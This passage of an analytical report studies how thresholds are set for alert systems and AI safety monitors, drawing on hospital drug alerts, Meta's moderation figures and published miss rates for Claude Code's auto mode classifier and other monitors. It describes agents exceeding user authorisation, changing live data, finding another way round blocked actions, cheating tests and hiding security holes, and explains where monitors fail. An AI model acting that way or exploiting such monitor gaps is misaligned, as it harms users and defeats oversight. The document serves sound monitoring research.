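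An earlier experiment at Google shows how often people leave real problems unfixed. In 2009, hundreds of engineers spent a week reviewing 3,954 warnings from a bug-finding program. They filed bug reports for 1,746 but fixed only 640. Sadowski and colleagues conclude that many of the warnings identified actual bugs, but that a significant fraction weren't important enough to fix.

A 10% limit makes sense for Google because a bug that slips past one check still faces human review and testing, but it makes much less sense for a monitor looking for rare sabotage. At θ = 2.0, perfect reviewers would dismiss 82% of the invented monitor's flags, so Google's rule would switch it off even though it was catching half of all harmful items.

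### Saved permissions in Claude Code

Users of Claude Code can write rules that let certain commands run without a permission prompt. Anthropic reported that 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one such rule for shell commands by June 2026, and that the share was rising by about five percentage points every five weeks.

Many of the rules are broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allow any shell command, and another 43% allow everything run through an interpreter such as Python. The second kind of rule is essentially as permissive as the first, because a Python program can run almost any command. A user who got tired of approving harmless scripts may have exempted much more than they intended.

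These rules are user configuration, not a learned monitor threshold. Nobody trained Claude Code's safety classifier on them, and one user's rule doesn't affect anyone else's prompts. The figures count people who have a rule, not rules per person, so they don't show how often users delete old ones. But as with the SigmaHQ exclusions described earlier, an exception made in a moment of irritation stays in force.

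Anthropic responded by limiting what the exceptions can do. In auto mode, where a classifier checks the agent's actions, Claude Code ignores any rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code and keeps the narrower ones. The broad rules stay in the user's settings and apply again when the user leaves auto mode.

### Does silencing some alerts restore attention to the rest?

A filter that discards some good flags can still make people safer if reviewers read the remaining ones properly. When Greptile's early customers got ten comments, they ignored all ten, including any that identified real problems. If reviewers fix half of the real problems in a crowded queue and nearly all of them in a short one, a filter that loses a fifth of the real problems still raises the share fixed from half to almost four-fifths.

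The best support for this comes from *Optimization of drug-drug interaction alert rules* (Simpao, Ahumada and Desai, 2015), a study of a children's hospital that deactivated drug-interaction warnings in three rounds after a committee judged them clinically irrelevant. Alerts to pharmacists fell from 59 to 25 per 100 orders. The rate of serious medication safety events also fell over the study period, and staff reported none linked to the deactivated warnings.

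The pharmacists may also have paid more attention. Their override rate fell from 93% to 86%, apparently the same result that Ancker and colleagues cite. Removing the alerts that pharmacists always overrode can't explain the fall, because Simpao and colleagues measured it on interaction alerts that the hospital had left unchanged. Something else could have changed over those three years, but the fall is still evidence in favour of pruning.

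A hospital in Baltimore in effect raised θ, but got weaker results. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) reports that in January 2014 the hospital stopped showing interaction warnings of intermediate severity and kept only the severe ones. The researchers compared the five months before and after the change, and analyzed orders that set off a single alert separately.

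| Type of alert | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Drug interaction | 398 of 19,217 (2.1%) | 175 of 4,461 (3.9%) |
| Duplicate drug | 1,429 of 18,544 (7.7%) | 1,799 of 23,290 (7.7%) |
| Drug allergy | 486 of 2,274 (21.4%) | 394 of 2,199 (17.9%) |

Staff didn't accept more of the duplicate and allergy warnings, which hadn't changed, as they should have if the shorter list had restored their attention. The acceptance rate for interaction warnings nearly doubled, but that could be because staff had always accepted severe warnings more often than intermediate ones. The number of interaction warnings they accepted fell from 398 to 175, although they placed about as many orders. The study didn't follow patients, so nobody knows whether accepting another 223 warnings would have made a difference to them.

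The children's hospital had a committee choose particular irrelevant warnings to silence, whereas the Baltimore hospital removed a whole severity class. AMIA's *Best Practices for Medication Alerts* advises hospitals to keep reviewing alerts that staff often override and to consider removing, editing or demoting them, so a person still decides what happens to each alert.

Outcome data like that from the children's hospital is scarce. *Post-implementation optimization of medication alerts in hospital computerized provider order entry systems*, a review of attempts to improve alerts after installation, found less reporting on how those attempts affected patients' care. *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts*, another review, found that some AI methods could predict how users would respond to an alert. Only two of the studies used AI-based alerts in hospital practice,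 and none included external validation.

### Recording more than a dismissal

The easiest improvement is to ask reviewers why they closed a flag. For an AI monitor, a short menu might include "harmless", "correct but no action needed", "duplicate", "planted test" and "closed unread". The last option would help distinguish reviewers who demand more evidence from those who skip half the queue.

"Correct but no action needed" may be the most useful choice, judging by hospital data. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92% of interaction alerts. The two most common reasons were that they would monitor the patient (33%) or adjust the dose (27%) as recommended. Doctors therefore said they would follow the alert's advice in about 60% of overrides, and a program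 that counted those as false positives would learn to suppress warnings that had worked.

A reason for dismissing an alert doesn't prove that anyone followed through. In *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019) note that many reasons are promises to do something after the alert is gone. Others leave the matter to another person, who often can't see the reason. An AI company could avoid this by making each menu option trigger the promised action, so that choosing "tell the agent's owner" sends the message.

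The added work depends on the number of decisions. If choosing a reason takes ten seconds, it would add about 46 minutes a week for the invented monitor's 275 flags, and about eight minutes for the 50 or so transcripts that people at Anthropic review. For a programmer who sees dozens of permission prompts in a session, the same menu would be one more thing to click through without reading. Programmers have little time to spare. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company. The median respondent already spent six to ten hours a week reviewing code, and developers who used AI to help with reviews didn't find it easier to keep up.

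### Checking the dismissals

Reviewers also make mistakes that a menu would not reveal, so some dismissed flags need a second reader. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, researchers examined 496 overridden drug-interaction alerts from primary care practices and judged 68% of the overrides appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to risks such as dangerously low blood pressure. The sample came from the 62 clinicians who overrode the most alerts, so the share of inappropriate overrides may be lower among other clinicians.

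*Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* describes a hospital that already does this kind of check. Prescribers overrode 88% of very severe alerts. Pharmacists reviewed overrides and recommended a change in 3.2% of the cases they reviewed, and prescribers accepted 79% of those recommendations. That is about 40 reviews for each accepted correction, which is a reasonable amount of work if the correction prevents a serious injury.

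Checking dismissals of an AI monitor's flags would take a similar amount of work. The reviewers from the previous section who demanded more evidence dismiss 238 of the 275 flags a week, and 21 of those dismissals are wrong. A second reader who checked a random tenth of the dismissals would read 24 items a week and find about two mistakes. At ten minutes each, that would take four hours a week. After ten weeks, the developer could estimate that about 9% of dismissals were wrong, with a standard error of about two percentage points.

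The second reader shouldn't see the first verdict, since they could easily defer to it. A second reader who is just as reluctant to uphold flags will also repeat many of the same mistakes. Even a perfect second reader would learn nothing about harmful items that scored below θ. Finding those requires random audits of unflagged items.

### Giving suppressions an end date

When a suppression expires, someone has to decide again whether it is justified. Expiry also produces new verdicts on alerts that people had stopped seeing, which Greptile's rule, as Daksh describes it, doesn't provide for. But the renewals add steady work. SigmaHQ's maintainers left roughly 1,340 exclusions in place, and if each one expired after a year, they would have about 26 to reconsider every week.

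If the period is too short, the alerts come back. *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* found that clinicians who postponed a reminder to help patients stop smoking saved no time compared with those who completed it, partly because the reminder fired again. The researchers suggest a longer interval, or a limit of two or three reminders per visit.

Whoever decides on a renewal also needs evidence, and a year without incidents is weak evidence. In *Preventing dispensing errors by alerting for drug confusions*, a survey of pharmacies, 52% of respondents opposed removing an alert just because a year had passed without an incident, since the alert might have prevented one. When a flag has been suppressed, a year without incidents could equally mean that nobody was looking. A developer could instead keep scoring the suppressed items without sending them to the queue,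 and show a random sample of 20 to whoever decides on the renewal. At two minutes an item, this adds 40 minutes to each decision, so it is probably worth doing only for suppressions that could hide serious harm.

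## What does content moderation show about appeals, user reports and thresholds?

Social media platforms run the largest system comparable to an AI monitor. Software scores posts, and the platform removes those above a threshold or sends them to a person. Unlike a monitor that gets one-sided feedback, a platform can learn about both kinds of error, because authors can appeal wrongful removals and anyone who sees a harmful post can report it.

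### Who complains

Appeals and user reports both have gaps. An author may not bother to appeal, and Meta doesn't allow appeals where there are extreme safety concerns, according to its *Community Standards Enforcement Report*. User reports are less reliable still. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how Pinterest measures harmful content, points out that some users don't report content they seek. A group that trades illegal drugs, for example, may have no member who wants to report it. Across Pinterest's policies, the amount of violating content that people saw correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports.

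The number of complaints also depends on how easy it is to complain. In a preliminary finding, the European Commission said that Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, makes reporting and appealing harder (Weatherbed, *Instagram and Facebook are breaking the EU's illegal content rules*).

For years, Facebook's best-known figure was its proactive rate, the share of removed posts that its software found before anyone reported them. For hate speech, the rate rose from 23.6% to over 97%, according to Facebook (2021). The rate leaves out every hateful post that Facebook didn't remove, so it doesn't measure recall. Facebook conceded that it "doesn't tell us what we are missing". Engadget's *Meta's latest transparency report details bullying on Facebook and Instagram* cites leaked documents in which the company's own researchers estimated that it acted on only 3% to 5% of hate speech. Facebook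 has disputed such claims, but both figures could be true. If a platform removes 40 of 1,000 hateful posts and its software found 39 of the 40, its proactive rate is 97.5% and its recall is 4%.

### What a reversal rate measures

EU law requires large platforms to publish how often they reverse decisions after a complaint. The figures below come from Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) and cover ordinary posts in the EU from January to June 2025.

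| Reason for removal | Removed | Appealed | Restored after appeal | Restored, as a share of appeals | Restored, as a share of removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 1,577,212 | 41,393 | 38,730 | 94% | 2.5% |
| Hateful conduct | 923,388 | 197,216 | 22,804 | 12% | 2.5% |
| Adult nudity | 2,884,181 | 396,344 | 218,366 | 55% | 7.6% |
| Spam | 10,943,611 | 389,031 | 105,829 | 27% | 1.0% |
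| All reasons | 23,800,120 | 2,253,559 | 786,034 | 35% | 3.3% |

Facebook restored the same share of removals for cybersecurity as for hateful conduct, but users appealed under 3% of the cybersecurity removals and 21% of the hateful-conduct ones. Judged by appeal outcomes alone, the cybersecurity removals therefore look almost always wrong and the hateful-conduct removals mostly right. Perhaps people who spread malicious links rarely appeal, while people accused of hatred often do.

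The last two columns don't show what share of removals were mistakes, because nobody rechecked most of the 21.5 million removals without an appeal. The share would be about 3% if all of those removals were correct, and 35% if they were wrong as often as the appealed ones. Both figures are approximate because some appeals concern earlier removals, and Meta cautions that not every restored post had been removed by mistake and that it doesn't restore every post that was.

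Sampling gives a better estimate of wrongful removals. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that reviewers relabel a sample of removed posts, sometimes with two people per post and a third to break ties. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* puts worldwide precision on Facebook at just over 90%, so about one removal in ten was wrong. If that rate held for the EU figures, Facebook made about 2.4 million mistakes there, and appeals corrected at most a third of them. The false-positive rate is far lower, since Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted.

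Platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed in two years, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). That is good evidence that appeals help many people, but weak evidence about the decisions nobody appealed.

Complaints about posts that stayed up have the same problem. Facebook received 1.9 million complaints from people whose reports it had first rejected, and it removed the post in about 10% of those cases. The Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that hears disputes from EU users, disagreed with platforms far more often. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), it overturned 63% of the decisions to leave a post up and 52% of the removals, counting only cases where it could review the content. The 10% and the 63% don't conflict, because people who take a dispute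 to an outside body probably have stronger cases than average, and the company is no longer judging its own decision.

In 72% of its decisions, the Centre found for the user by default, without judging the content, because the platform hadn't supplied the post or account content in question. This is a bit like a reviewer closing a flag without reading it. Counting these defaults, the Centre ruled against platforms 88% of the time.

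Meta uses appeals mainly to detect problems with its classifiers. After launching a new classifier, it tracks how many posts the classifier removes, how many authors appeal and how often they win. If the numbers look abnormal, engineers may investigate, for instance by sending a sample of recent decisions to human labellers. This seems sensible, since a sudden jump in successful appeals can expose a fault even when their usual level means little. But appeals don't increase when a classifier misses more harmful posts, so a jump in appeals can't reveal that fault.

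### Meta raises its thresholds

In January 2025 Meta decided to remove less content. It had estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024, excluding large spam attacks, may have been mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* lists the changes. Automated detection would focus on illegal and severe violations, and Meta would rely more on user reports for lesser ones. Meta switched off error-prone systems while it worked on them. It also raised the confidence thresholds for removal and sometimes added layers of review.

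Complaints about wrongful removals were not the only cause. Zuckerberg (2025), in *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes*, presented the decision as a return to free expression and said that governments and the media had pushed for more and more censorship. The announcement came less than two weeks before Donald Trump began his second term as US president. A business lecturer quoted by Fortune (2025) called the new policy a tactic to win favour with the incoming administration and save money on moderation.

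Meta also loosened the rules themselves. Fortune reports, for example, that users may now call gay people mentally ill. A post that counted as a missed violation in December could count as harmless in February, so comparisons of hateful content before and after the change are hard to interpret.

Meta reported that it had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States by the end of March, and its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* put the reduction at more than 75% by the summer. These figures count mistakes, and the digital-rights group SMEX objected that a platform that removes fewer posts makes fewer wrongful removals even if its judgement is no better. Meta's own reports show that its proactive enforcement fell by roughly half in the months after the rule change, according to WIRED's *Racist comments targeting politicians tripled since Meta relaxed its rules* (2026). Halving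 removals at constant precision would also halve the mistakes.

Precision seems to have improved, from between 80% and 90% in December 2024 to about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram in Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). But if the share of wrong removals fell from 15% to 9% and the number of removals stayed the same, mistakes would fall by only 40%. The rest of the 75% drop in mistakes probably came from removing less content. This comparison is rough because it compares an American count with worldwide percentages.

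### Measuring what stayed up

Platforms check what stayed up, flagged or not, by estimating prevalence, the share of all content views that went to violating posts. Facebook (2019) explained that it draws a sample of views and labels how much of the content shouldn't have been there. Dobi and colleagues write the quantity as

prevalence = Σ *C*ⱼ*Y*ⱼ / Σ *C*ⱼ

where *C*ⱼ is the number of views of post *j*, and *Y*ⱼ is 1 if the post breaks the rules and 0 if it doesn't.

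Suppose a platform has a billion views a day. One gory video gets 690,000 of them, and 1,000 violent threats get 10 views each. Violating posts account for 700,000 views, a prevalence of 0.07%. If the platform labels 100,000 randomly chosen views correctly, it should find about 70 violating ones, which gives a 95% range of roughly 0.054% to 0.086%.

About 69 of those 70 views are of the video. If the platform removes the video and leaves every threat up, prevalence falls by almost 99%, to 0.001%. A new sample of 100,000 views would include one view of a threat on average, with a 37% chance of including none. A platform could therefore report very low prevalence while missing all the threats, any of which might matter more than the video.

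Labelling errors can also swamp a rare harm. Suppose labellers recognise 90% of violating views, but also mark 0.02% of harmless views as violating. With the video still up, they would report a prevalence of 0.083% instead of 0.07%. Dobi and colleagues give a standard correction, which subtracts the false-alarm rate and divides by the difference between the two rates:

(0.083% − 0.02%) / (90% − 0.02%) = 0.07%

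After the video is gone, the same labellers would report about 0.021%, and nearly all of that would be error. The correction still works in principle, but only if the platform knows the 0.02% error rate very precisely.

Prevalence also differs from the miss rate because it includes views that a post collected before the platform removed it, and it rises when people post more violating material, even if the software catches the same share as before. The method hardly suits some harms. Bullying often depends on how the target takes a remark, which a labeller can't see. Meta (2026) told a UK parliamentary committee that it could not provide prevalence figures for misinformation in the same way as for bullying.

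Prevalence estimates also depend on who labels the sample. Meta had replaced about half of its human moderation with AI by June 2026, according to the OECD's *Meta Replaces Human Content Moderators with AI, Raising Rights Concerns* (2026), and Meta announced in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* that AI would also help to measure prevalence. If the models that label the sample miss the same harmful posts as the models that remove posts, the prevalence estimate will be too low. Pinterest also labels its samples with a language model, but it keeps that model separate from its enforcement systems and has people check a random portion of the labels.

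### What the higher thresholds let through

Most categories of violating content stayed about as prevalent as before, according to Meta. The clearest exception was violent and graphic content on Facebook.

| Period | Prevalence | Meta's explanation of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | Before the new policy |
| Q1 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and work to reduce mistakes |
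| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for the people who label samples |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automated detection |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Prevalence tripled in a year and a half. Meta attributed part of the first rise, and a further rise in the second quarter of 2025, to its effort to make fewer mistakes. Raising the thresholds therefore increased prevalence, but it is unclear by how much because the labelling changed at the same time.

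Bullying on Facebook rose slightly in early 2025, from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. Adult nudity there fell from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% by mid-2026, after Meta used language models to close gaps in enforcement. These figures all come from Meta, and they suggest it got a large cut in wrongful removals in exchange for a modest increase in views of harmful content, outside the graphic category.

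Outsiders can't draw a random sample of Facebook views, so they have to study the content they can access. In June 2026, the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate published *Safety Off* (ASIS International, 2026), which used AI to classify comments aimed at politicians on Facebook in the six months before and after the change. According to WIRED, violent threats rose from 1,800 to 7,600, hate speech from 6,900 to 30,000, and bullying and harassment from 15,700 to 39,900.

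The sample also grew, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million comments, according to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*. As a share of comments, threats rose from 0.08% to 0.14% and hate speech from 0.31% to 0.54%, an increase of about 70% in each. Bullying stayed at 0.71%. These increases are still worrying, but they are much smaller than the fourfold jump in the headlines, and the heated politics of early 2025 may explain some of the rise.

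Meta replied that the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase in 2025. Both can be true, because comments on politicians' posts are a tiny part of what people see on Facebook, so a sharp rise there might not show in the average.

The Oversight Board, which Meta funds but which decides cases independently, raised a similar worry about averages. In *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms*, published in April 2025, it criticized Meta for announcing the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure". It asked Meta to assess whether less automated detection would have uneven effects around the world, especially in countries at war or in crisis. In the same set of decisions, it ordered Meta to remove three posts advocating violence against Muslims and immigrants during the 2024 British riots. Those posts predate the new thresholds, but rare, severe misses like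 these would barely change a worldwide prevalence figure.

### Agents without witnesses

An AI developer could label a random sample of agent activity, whether or not the monitor flagged it, as Meta does with content. Meta could tell from its sample that graphic content had become more prevalent after it raised its thresholds, which a count of appeals would not have revealed. If the developer let people appeal a monitor's decisions, it would still learn little about the decisions nobody appealed, which is also the problem with Facebook's EU figures. For example, if a monitor pauses 1,000 agents, 20 owners complain and 15 of them are right, the developer has learned of 15 mistakes and very little about the other 980 pauses.

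User reports carry over to AI monitoring much less well. An engineer will notice if an agent deletes their files. But if an agent cheats to make a program pass its tests, the engineer may be pleased that the tests pass, like Pinterest users who don't report content they were looking for. If an agent hides a security hole in the code, it may go unnoticed. Complaints about AI monitors would therefore come mostly from people whose agents were stopped, and a developer who set θ by complaints would tend to raise it.

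Sampling by views doesn't transfer to AI agents either. It makes sense to weight a post by its audience because posts usually do harm by being seen, but an agent can wipe a database with a single command that nobody reads. A developer would have to weight transcripts by something else, such as what the agent had permission to change. Labelling would also be harder. A moderator can usually recognise a gory video on sight, but well-hidden sabotage may look like ordinary work even to a reviewer who reads the whole transcript.

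## What do AI developers know about what their monitors miss?

Developers can't count harmful actions that nobody noticed, so they mostly test monitors on harmful actions they have collected or written themselves. The resulting miss rate depends heavily on where the examples came from. Anthropic has published the most detailed figures, for the classifier that allows or blocks Claude Code's actions. The evidence in this section comes from AI monitors rather than comparable fields, but no published test tracks a monitor's miss rate over months of use.

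### Two stages and three test sets

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the auto mode classifier as of March 2026. Low-risk actions, such as reading a file, go ahead unchecked, and the classifier judges the rest in two stages. First, a language model gives a quick yes or no on whether to block the action, with instructions to block if in doubt. If the answer is yes, the model reviews the same information again, this time reasoning step by step. Claude Code blocks the action only if the second answer is also yes.

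Anthropic tested the classifier on ordinary tool calls (single requests to run a command or use another program) and on two sets of dangerous actions. One set, the "overeager" actions, contains real cases in which Claude tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised.

| Test set | Size | Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls from Anthropic employees' sessions | 10,000 | False-positive rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
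| Real overeager actions | 52 | Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Miss rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false positives, but also about 11% of the correct blocks on overeager actions. If one in 1,000 actions reaching the classifier were dangerous (an invented figure), the first stage alone would block 934 dangerous actions and about 85,000 harmless ones out of every million. Both stages together would block 830 dangerous actions and about 4,000 harmless ones, so the share of blocks that are correct would rise from 1% to 17%. The second stage is worthwhile for most users, but it lets through another 104 dangerous actions.

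Even the false positives produce little feedback. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude Code notifies the agent, which usually finds another way to do the job. The user has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Many users will therefore never hear about a wrong block, let alone report it.

### Where the 52 actions came from

A miss rate of 17% on 52 actions means nine misses, and so few cases leave a 95% range of roughly 9% to 30%. (The 6.6% would be about three and a half actions, so it is presumably an average over repeated runs.)

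The test set has only 52 dangerous actions, but the way Anthropic found them is a bigger problem. Each came from a session in which an employee refused the action or something flagged it afterwards, so the set excludes any dangerous action that escaped notice both times. Suppose people or monitors notice half of all dangerous actions, and the classifier misses 17% of those and 50% of the rest. Its true miss rate would then be about a third.

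The selection could also make the classifier look worse than it is. Employees know what they meant by a request, so they may have refused actions that would have looked fine to anyone else. Anthropic's account of the misses gives this some support. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of each rewording outweighed its benefits.

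While designing the classifier, Anthropic also tuned the first stage on these actions and used them to compare versions that were given more or less of the transcript. The version that does best on a small set tends to do worse on new data, so 52 new actions would probably produce somewhat more misses.

The 10,000 ordinary tool calls don't show how often the classifier misses dangerous ones. It blocked about 40 of them, and Anthropic doesn't report checking the rest for dangerous calls. At the invented rate of one in 1,000, about ten would have been dangerous, and the classifier would have let through one or two without anyone knowing.

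### Attacks written for the test

Real test cases are scarce, but a developer can write thousands of synthetic ones and know the right answer to each. The synthetic cases are also good for checking whether a change to a monitor has helped.

In a two-week pilot that Anthropic reported in August 2026, Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo then showed Anthropic a set of successful attacks. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting, and Apollo retested it on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The classifier now caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Overall, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

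The results on unseen attacks make the improvement convincing, because Anthropic could not have tailored the classifier to those attacks. The 7% miss rate may be slightly too low, since it includes attacks that Anthropic had studied. If the miss rate on the unseen attacks also started at 12%, halving it to 6% and adding 2% of the other 88% would give about 8%.

Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, because Apollo's attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. The real rate could be lower, since Apollo designed the attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses, which should make them harder to catch than average. It could also be higher, since open malice may be easier to recognise than misplaced helpfulness. In March the classifier missed 17% of the real overeager actions but only 6% of the synthetic leaks. In the experiment with 1,053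 testers, it missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Because the miss rate varies with the examples as well as the version of the classifier, a developer who wants to know whether a monitor is getting worse has to compare results on the same examples.

Counting blocks in ordinary use doesn't help much either. Anthropic reports that at Gusto, a payroll software company, about 10% of sessions included a block, and calls this evidence that auto mode is doing real work. That may be true, but false positives alone could produce the same figure. If the false-positive rate is 0.4% and a session contains 26 harmless actions that the classifier checks, the chance of at least one wrong block is

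1 − 0.996²⁶ ≈ 10%

### Everything the employees reported

According to GovAI, OpenAI reports that the monitor for its internal agents flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. This is somewhat reassuring, because a monitor that missed obvious misbehaviour would have failed this test. But GovAI objects that the result shows little if employees catch only obvious misbehaviour.

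Suppose agents misbehave 100 times, 20 times obviously and 80 times subtly. Employees report the 20 obvious cases, and the monitor flags all of those and ten of the subtle ones. OpenAI's statement would be true, and the monitor would have found cases that no employee had noticed, but its recall would be 30%. The number of reports also matters, because if employees had reported only ten cases, flagging all ten would still be consistent with a miss rate of up to about 26% on cases of that kind.

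GovAI's objection to Anthropic's reporting on its internal monitoring concerns a later step. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how many of those attacks survive the automated filters and reach a human reviewer. The chance that somebody acts on a harmful transcript is a product of several shares:

share monitored × share flagged × share kept by the filters × share escalated by reviewers

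Multiplying invented shares of 95%, 90%, 50% and 80% gives 34%. The monitor would flag 90% of the attacks it saw, but the company would act on only about a third of attacks.

GovAI recommends that companies publish four numbers:

- the share of model output they monitor, for each type of deployment
- the share of synthetic attacks that the pipeline sends to human review
- the share of those attacks that reviewers escalate
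- the delay between an attack and its detection

Its fifth recommendation is to make the synthetic attacks resemble what a misaligned model might really do, because otherwise the second and third numbers mean little. If the attacks were realistic, anyone could multiply the first three numbers to estimate how much harmful activity the company would act on. Companies already have most of what they need to calculate these numbers, since they run synthetic attacks and would only have to follow each one to the end of the pipeline. On the first number, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company has expanded its offline monitoring to cover "most other forms" of internal agent use, which is progress but doesn't give a percentage.

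Developers sometimes discover what their monitors missed. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reports that some security incidents during Anthropic's own testing at first went undetected. It also reports that one person from METR spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several weaknesses the company hadn't known about. Searching old transcripts can also reveal misses, but it takes a lot of work. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Anthropic's search flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review, and the company didn't find an incident from January until August.

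These discoveries show that serious incidents can go unnoticed for months. They don't provide a miss rate, because a search for one kind of incident leaves out other kinds, and the company's monitors may not have covered all activity at the time.

### When no threshold fits the budget

Many researchers test monitors under a review budget. In trusted monitoring, an often weaker model that the developer considers safe scores the work of a less trusted model, and people review the most suspicious items up to the budget. When harm is rare, nearly all flags are false positives, so the budget in effect limits the false-positive rate.

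Sometimes no threshold can meet that limit. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, explain why. Monitors often score items on a short scale, such as 1 to 10, so many items tie. Let φ be the share of harmless items that get the top score. A threshold that flags anything at all must flag everything with the top score, so

false-positive rate = P(score ≥ θ | harmless) ≥ P(top score | harmless) = φ

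If 15% of harmless items get the top score of 10 (φ = 15%) and the false-positive budget is 10%, a threshold (θ) of 10 exceeds the budget by flagging 15% of harmless items, and any higher threshold flags nothing.

Pramod and colleagues had this problem with several monitors. They tested some on prompt injection, in which outside text, such as an email, gives the agent malicious instructions. They could not get one monitor's false-positive rate below 63% or another's below 86%. Averaging five scores for each item broke some ties, but not when the model gave a harmless item the top score every time. Changing the question worked much better. The monitor stuck at 63% had been rating the whole conversation, and when the researchers asked it to rate only what the agent did, it caught 99.7% of the attacks within a 10% budget.

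Large deployments have review budgets far below 10%. Anthropic's most-used internal platform produces an estimated 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. If 1% of them were harmless but tied at the top score, even the highest usable threshold would flag 500,000 to a million a week, at least five times as many as the company's monitors flag now. Reviewers could stay within the budget by randomly sampling the tied transcripts, but which harmful ones they saw would then depend on chance.

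Even without ties, a monitor can rank items well and still be useless within a small budget. Researchers usually summarise ranking by the AUROC, the chance that a random harmful item scores higher than a random harmless one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested monitors that use a model's internal activity. One had an AUROC of 0.957 but caught 64% of the target cases at a threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate. Another had an AUROC of 0.92 and caught none of the 38 target cases.

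This can happen because what a monitor catches on a small budget depends entirely on the highest-scoring harmless items. If 6% of harmless items score above every harmful item and the other 94% score below every harmful item, the AUROC is 0.94, but a 5% budget covers only harmless items.

Thresholds can also go wrong when the tasks change. Gao set thresholds on one group of tasks to keep false alarms below 10%. On new tasks from the same benchmark, AgentDojo, the rate was between 18.7% and 20.0%. Gao calculated that a rate of at least 18.7% would occur by chance less than 0.2% of the time, so the new tasks probably differed from the old ones in a way that affected the rate. The test was small, with 75 harmless cases and one fairly small model, but it is direct evidence of a monitor losing calibration without any feedback from reviewers.

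Setting a threshold for a very low false-positive rate also takes a lot of harmless examples. Suppose a developer scores *m* of them and sets θ just above the highest score. To be 95% confident that the true false-positive rate is at most α, the developer needs

*m* ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − α)

That comes to 29 examples for a 10% limit, 59 for a 5% limit and nearly 3,000 for a 0.1% limit. The examples must be independent, so 3,000 steps from a single task are not enough. One of Gao's tests had only 23 independent examples, too few even for the 10% limit, and the method correctly set no threshold. AI companies have plenty of harmless transcripts, but somebody has to check that they are harmless, and they have to resemble future traffic.

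### The same threshold on a different model

Developers often replace the models behind their monitors, and a threshold that suits one model may not suit the next. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six inexpensive language models, given the same instructions and threshold, could spot reward hacking in about 5,000 examples. Their false-positive rates ranged from 2.2% to 35.3%.

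Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) shows such differences in more detail. Apollo had 16 models rate 2,904 coding sessions with inserted failures for severity, on a scale from 1 to 10. In one session, an agent that was supposed to fix a bug and write tests instead ran a full production process and changed live data. In another, an agent saved a website token that was public by design.

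| Scored by | Changed live data | Saved a public token |
|---|---|---|
| Reference score | 8 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 7 |

At θ = 7, GPT-5.5 flags both sessions, GPT-5.4 flags only the serious one, and the other three models flag neither. If a developer switched from GPT-5.4 to Opus 4.8 and kept θ at 7, sessions like the serious one would no longer appear in the queue.

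Apollo found that averaging the scores of different models worked better than asking one model several times, because repeated answers have the same bias, while different models' biases partly cancel. Models from the same company often made similar errors, so the best combinations mixed companies. Averaging also produces scores between whole numbers, which allows finer thresholds. However, other language models produced the reference scores. Apollo's staff agreed with 99 of the 100 they checked, but those models could still share blind spots with the monitors under test.

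### Misbehaviour the monitor hasn't met

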